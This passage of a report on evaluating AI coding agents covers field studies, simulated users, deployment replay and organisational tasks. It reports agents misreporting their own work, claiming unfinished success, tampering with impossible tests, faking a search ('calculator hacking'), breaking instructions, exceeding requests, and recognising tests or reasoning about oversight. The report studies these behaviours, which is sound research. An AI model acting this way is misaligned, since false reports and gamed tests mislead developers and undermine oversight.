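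Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a broader definition and a larger sample of 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. Of these sessions, 5,785 came from an early release of SWE-chat, and the rest came from developers who had saved their chat histories to public repositories with a tool called SpecStory.

An episode counted as misalignment only when the developer visibly corrected the agent or objected to its work. GPT-5.4 found 29,896 possible episodes, and a second pass kept the 16,118 that had enough support in the conversation. Two people checked 200 of these and judged 93 percent to be genuine. The table shows the most common types, and an episode can belong to more than one.

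| Type of episode | All | In code editors | In the terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| Misdiagnosed the technical problem | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |

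These are shares of episodes, not sessions. Agents in the terminal had fewer episodes per user message than agents in editors (0.051 versus 0.132), but a larger share of their episodes involved broken instructions. Terminal and editor users also used different agents for different work, so the terminal itself may not be the cause of these differences.

In 90.5 percent of the 16,118 episodes, the developer lost only effort or trust, and 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. Serious damage was rare partly because developers were watching. Only 9.3 percent of episodes had a visible resolution, and in 91.5 percent of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. Agents corrected themselves without prompting in 3 percent.

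Tang and colleagues counted about 3,600 episodes of misreporting, or roughly 18 per 100 sessions, ten times Transluce's rate of severe overselling. Different definitions explain much of the gap. Tang and colleagues included any premature report of success that a developer disputed, even if it was an honest mistake, and one session could contain several. Transluce counted only severe cases, but included false reports that the developer never noticed.

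Relying on developers' objections also distorts the mix of problems recorded. A developer who sees an agent ignore an instruction will probably complain, but may fix a small bug without mentioning it, and might not object to a false report from the agent if it is convincing. The sample favours early adopters who make their logs public, and it probably underrepresents private company projects.

From February 2025 to April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell, while broken instructions and misreporting made up a growing share of those episodes. Because the overall rate fell, neither necessarily became more frequent. The increase in misreporting's share wasn't statistically significant within editor sessions or terminal sessions alone, so the growing number of terminal sessions may account for part of the increase.

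Episodes also tended to recur within a repository. After a session with at least one episode, the next session in the same repository had one 51.9 percent of the time, compared with 33.6 percent after a session with none. The risk therefore seems to depend on something about the project, the developer or the setup, and a benchmark that gives every model the same few projects can't capture that variation.

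### From a test result to a rate at work

Rare misconduct is difficult to study without contrived tests. If a model misbehaves severely in 2 percent of realistic sessions, a test with 50 such sessions has a 36 percent chance of finding no cases at all (0.98⁵⁰). To have an 80 percent chance of telling a model with a 2 percent rate from one with a 1 percent rate, evaluators would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99) / 0.01² ≈ 2,300 sessions per model.

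Putting an impossible requirement in every task makes misconduct common enough to study with far fewer runs. But the result is then a conditional rate: how often the agent tampers, given an impossible test. To turn it into a rate at work, evaluators also need to know how often that situation arises:

misconduct per session = Σ (share of sessions with situation *i*) × (misconduct rate in situation *i*).

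Suppose an agent tampers in 20 percent of tasks that have impossible tests. If 1 percent of real sessions contain such a test, impossible tests lead to tampering in 0.2 percent of sessions. If 10 percent do, they lead to tampering in 2 percent. Even a perfectly realistic audit can't show how often real sessions contain an impossible test, and neither Transluce nor Tang and colleagues measured this.

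## Can evaluations be made to resemble real use?

Researchers can bring a test closer to real use by adding a simulated user, replaying recorded conversations with a new model, or having agents do an organisation's actual work. All three reveal things that a single clean request can't, but they cost more and add new sources of error. A minimal harness is still better for some questions.

### A user who explains the task bit by bit

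In the JetBrains task-flow experiment, the messages were fixed in advance, so the user couldn't react to the agent's mistakes. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) used a second language model to play the user and respond to the agent's work. It took 75 tasks from three benchmarks, including SWE-bench Pro, and gave the full instructions only to the simulated user.

The user opens with a short, vague request and approves almost any reasonable plan. After the agent commits some code, the user inspects it with search and file-reading commands, then raises one problem at a time. If the agent asks about something the instructions don't cover, the user lets the agent decide. Before approving the work, the user looks for any required name, field or behaviour that hasn't come up yet. The run ends when the agent submits, and the original benchmark's tests grade the final code.

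In one task, the user asks for a way to carry several independent data streams over one network connection. After seeing the plan, the user adds that one function must return an error. Each later message comes after the agent has committed another version, and together these messages specify the configuration fields, six counters and the exact form of the function that opens a stream.

The user's manner is based on the most common type of developer in SWE-chat, an experienced one who leaves the coding to the agent, writes short messages and criticises details. Most models ran in their maker's own harness, such as Claude Code or Codex, and each model used the same harness for both versions of a task.

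| Model | Solved, full instructions | Solved, simulated user | Steps per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% | 56 → 181 | $5.09 → $11.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% | 109 → 425 | $2.78 → $9.84 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | 72 → 217 | $2.55 → $7.40 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% | 86 → 144 | Not given |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.8% | 54 → 175 | $2.96 → $6.10 |

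The two strongest models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, lost about half their score but kept the top two places. Sonnet 4.6 rose from last to third, but the bottom three models are only four points apart with the simulated user, so their order could easily be due to chance.

GPT-5.5 classified the causes of 287 failed runs. Ordinary programming errors and forgotten requirements each made up about a third of the causes. In one run, the user had asked for a notification whenever a message consumer was cancelled. When the agent later added a way to promote consumers by hand, it left the notification out of the new code. This kind of mistake can't happen in a test with a single request, because every requirement arrives at once.

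### How much of the drop comes from the simulator?

About 12 percent of the recorded causes came from the simulated user never mentioning something the tests required. For example, one test called a function without its second argument, but the user's messages didn't specify that the argument was optional, so an agent that did everything the user asked would still have failed.

A comparison with a plainer user suggests that the simulator may account for more of the drop than that. Raghavendra and colleagues removed the user's detailed personality and had it simply introduce the requirements when asked. Conversations became about half as long for most models, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each solved only 29.3 percent of tasks, compared with 25.3 and 22.7 percent when the same model played the detailed user. At least three-quarters of their drop from the single-request scores therefore remained.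 The simulator may have lost some details when retelling a task whose tests depend on exact names. The agents also had to write a plan and commit each revision, which could have affected the result.

The choice of model to play the user also matters. With Claude Opus 4.7 as the user, GPT-5.5 came first, two tasks ahead of Opus 4.8. With GPT-5.5 as the user, Opus 4.8 came first by five tasks. As the user, GPT-5.5 followed the personality instructions better than Opus 4.7 did, sent nearly twice as many messages and inspected the code four to five times as often. Leads of two and five tasks are small out of 75, but they show that a close ranking may depend on which model plays the user.

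Even a well-behaved simulator leaves out some of what people do. The simulated user in SWE-INTERACT can't edit the code, and it can't interrupt the agent because it can speak only when the agent sends a message. Raghavendra and colleagues also cite studies that found simulated users too cooperative and too similar in style, which can inflate an agent's success rate.

### Four kinds of user

In *SWE-JOURNEY*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared different kinds of user on much longer jobs. Each of their 30 tasks contains about 20 linked requests. To keep agents from finding the answers online, they had language models invent the requests and write the reference code and tests. The model GLM-5.2 plays the simulated user, with one of four personalities based on SWE-chat.

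The user also has a confidence score, which starts at 50 and can change by up to 10 points after each exchange. Low confidence makes the user more sceptical and controlling. If the score falls below 10, the agent gets a final warning. At zero, the user gives up, as a customer might switch to another product. A session also ends when the user has marked every request as done or failed, or when the number of turns reaches three times the number of requests.

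For comparison, eleven of the thirteen models also received all the requirements in one message. The table gives their average results on the tests for new features.

| User | Behaviour | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Non-coder | Describes symptoms, may suggest a wrong direction and later change course, checks nothing | 21.8% |
| Product manager | States stable goals briefly, checks nothing | 28.4% |
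| New developer | Directs each step, may change course, makes single checks | 34.1% |
| Software architect | Agrees on the approach first, adds detail, tests systematically | 75.9% |
| None | Gives all requirements in one message | 60.3% |

A conversation can therefore help as well as hurt. All eleven models did better with the architect than with the single message, but the comparison favours the architect in two ways. The simulator can run the hidden tests, so an architect can report failures that a real user might not find. The agent also gets up to 250 steps after every message, so an average architect session of about 26 messages allows roughly 6,500 steps, compared with 2,000 in the single-message version.

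The non-coder result needs similar caution. Non-coders in SWE-chat tended to have stable goals, but Deng and colleagues made the simulated non-coder change direction so that it would differ more from the product manager. They based it on only 27 sessions, about 1 percent of those they grouped by expertise, although it counts for a quarter of each model's score. They say the four simulated users aren't meant to reflect how common each kind of behaviour is.

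GLM-5.2 wrote the simulated user's messages and apparently also rated how natural they were. A separate check rejected messages that revealed hidden information or sounded out of character. If three attempts failed, the simulator revised the last one once more to keep it in character, then used it. Ratings from real developers would be better evidence of realism.

Rankings changed much less than scores. Across the eleven models, the rank correlation between the single-message and conversational results was 0.87, where 1 would mean the same order. Hy4-Preview came first in both, and the largest changes in rank were three places. All these runs used mini-SWE-agent, so they measure the effect of the user, not the effect of a production harness.

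Conversations also reveal differences that test scores don't measure. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol passed similar shares of the new-feature tests, 52.2 and 51.5 percent, but Claude Opus 5 asked the user for information or a decision in 55 percent of its turns, compared with 19 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some developers would strongly prefer one style over the other.

### Replaying recorded conversations

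A recorded conversation already has a real user, so nobody has to invent one. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tested a way to forecast a new model's behaviour from conversations with an older one. The method, called Deployment Simulation, works as follows:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations, with identifying details removed.
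2. Keep each conversation up to one of the user's messages and delete everything after it.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Use another model to label misconduct in the replies and calculate how often each type occurs.
5. After release, label real replies from the new model in the same way and compare the rates.

The main experiments used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, not coding sessions. The researchers forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show each of 20 behaviours, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished work it hadn't. They registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release.

 

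After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before any of its members looked at the outcomes. The team therefore made its final forecasts without knowing the results, but not entirely before the release.

Overall, the simulation's predictions were no more accurate than assuming that each behaviour would stay as common as it had been with GPT-5.2. The simulation did better when a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, with a smaller error than that assumption for 8 of those 11 behaviours. But evaluators can't know in advance which rates will change that much. Over three releases, the simulation also correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 changes that large in disallowed content, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

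### What an error factor of 1.5 means

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error factor of 1.5 for forecasts across the GPT-5 series, where

error factor = the larger of (forecast / actual rate) and (actual rate / forecast).

Suppose a new model will invent a tool result in 6 of every 100,000 replies. A forecast that is off by a factor of 1.5 would be 4 or 9 per 100,000. If the service sends 10 million replies a day, there would be 600 cases a day, and the forecast would be 400 or 900. Such a forecast is accurate enough to tell a rare problem from a common one, but not to detect a 20 percent improvement.

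Chance alone can cause an error of this size. In a sample of 100,000 replies, evaluators would find six cases on average, and the count would typically vary by about √6, or 2.4. If a behaviour occurs once in 200,000 replies, a sample of that size has a 37 percent chance of containing no cases. OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure rarer behaviours.

Half the errors were larger than the median of 1.5. The largest for GPT-5.4 involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2, an error factor of 21. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real systems, which better engineering might reduce.

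### Does the model recognise a replay as a test?

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether complete records came from real use or a test. They also searched the model's reasoning for signs that it suspected an alignment test or was thinking about oversight.

| Source | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
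| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29% |
| Tests for cheating | 100% | 1.2% | 76% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 62% |

Replays were about as hard to recognise as real conversations, while SWE-bench tasks were easy to recognise. The judge often relied on the format, such as a request to produce a file called solution.py. But the real conversations came from ChatGPT, so part of the gap may reflect the difference between chat and coding. A comparison with real Codex sessions would be fairer to SWE-bench.

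### Replaying coding sessions

Replay is harder for a coding agent because its next turn may involve hundreds of tool calls. The files and online services it used may have changed since the recording, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage evaluators want to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 simulate the tool results.

They used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had worked with Codex. The tool simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool results and read-only versions of online services. If the new agent issued a command that needed only the code, the simulator could run it and return the real output.

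A judge then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6 percent of the time without the extra materials and 49.5 percent of the time, about chance, with all of them. Anthropic's audits with real deployment material reached 32.8 percent on a similar measure, though with a different judge and task.

When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with the same model, misconduct was about as common as in the originals. They forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more in most categories, but they don't compare that forecast with what happened after release. OpenAI's staff may also use Codex differently than its customers do.

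The method regenerates only one turn, so the history still contains the older model's work, and no user responds to what the new model does. In early trials, simulating further turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts, but those forecasts were for chat. A coding agent whose rule-following weakens over several requests could still look better in a replay than in use.

### Public conversations instead of private ones

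Outside researchers rarely have access to a company's conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error factor was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. A few large errors raise both averages above the median of 1.5.

Forecasts from public chat data are much less accurate for agents. Sheahan and Carroll's *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026) found errors about 37 times as large for the six behaviours most closely tied to agent work. WildChat conversations are mostly short and involve little tool use. SWE-chat would be a closer match for coding, but someone with private records would have to check forecasts based on it in the same way.

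Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from four companies. For the 11 models that also had published scores from Petri, the automated auditing tool, the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. An artificial test may therefore rank models correctly even if it can't estimate how often they misbehave in real use. But both rankings might mostly reflect general quality, such as how well a model follows instructions, rather than the serious misconduct Petri is designed to find.

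### An organisation's own work

The research institute Epoch AI tests models on tasks its staff do regularly and grades the results by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that many benchmarks include only work that is easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the benchmark. In the October 2026 round, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65 percent each.

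*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard for employees. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra nearly tied on Epoch's index, which combines benchmark results into one number, but Fable scored 17 points higher on the real work.

An overall index can hide differences between kinds of work. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that the previous version of Astra led the previous version of Fable by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

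The 17-point gap is less certain than it looks, because it would equal less than two full tasks if the November round had about as many tasks as the October one. Most of the examples Epoch describes also aren't coding, so the result doesn't show which model is the better coding agent. It is mainly useful to Epoch, which can see how much of its own work each model does well enough to use.

### The case for keeping simple harnesses

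A minimal harness makes models easier to compare. Every model in mini-SWE-agent gets the same short instructions and the same tool, whereas in Claude Code or Codex, part of the result may come from instructions the developer wrote for its own model. A minimal harness also shows what a model does by default.

Running all models in the same harness leaves fewer explanations for a difference in their scores other than the models themselves. It doesn't put them on an equal footing, though, because developers train their models in particular harnesses.

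Tests with full instructions are also cheaper than tests with a simulated user. At the prices in SWE-INTERACT, $1,000 pays for 196 attempts by Opus 4.8 with full instructions, but only 84 with a simulated user. At the success rates Opus 4.8 achieved, the standard error would be about 3.6 percentage points with full instructions and 4.8 with a simulated user. In SWE-JOURNEY, a session with Claude Opus 5 cost $42 on average.

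Simple tests are also easier to repeat. Researchers can save a small harness and run it unchanged years later, while a company may update its coding agent every week. A simulated user adds a second model, whose messages vary between runs and whose provider could change or withdraw it. Tests built from private conversations are even harder for others to repeat, because the conversations are difficult to share.

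The evidence on rankings also supports simple tests. Deng and colleagues found that models ranked in nearly the same order with and without a conversation, and changing the harness usually moves success rates on single repairs by only a few points. A more realistic test may add little except expense for someone who wants to know which of two models is clearly better at well-specified repairs. This argument doesn't apply to honesty or obedience to project rules, which most repair benchmarks don't grade.

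### Which test answers which question?

| Question | Most suitable test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Which model solves more clearly described repairs? | Minimal harness | Small differences may not hold in another harness |
| Can an agent work out what a user wants and remember it? | Simulated user | The result depends on how the simulator behaves |
| How often will a new model mislead users in ordinary work? | Replay of recorded use | Needs representative records and misses very rare behaviour |
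| Can a model do this organisation's work? | The organisation's own tasks | Few tasks and slow grading |
| Can a model behave dangerously in a rare situation? | A contrived test | Doesn't show how often the situation occurs |

A company choosing a coding agent could use public scores to make a shortlist and then test the finalists on its own repositories. It would need more tasks than it might expect. In Liu and Han's study, two models in the same harness had different outcomes on 26 percent of hard tasks. With 30 tasks and that rate of disagreement, chance alone would produce a gap of more than

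1.96 × √(0.26/30) ≈ 18 points

about one time in 20. With 200 tasks, the figure falls to about 7 points.
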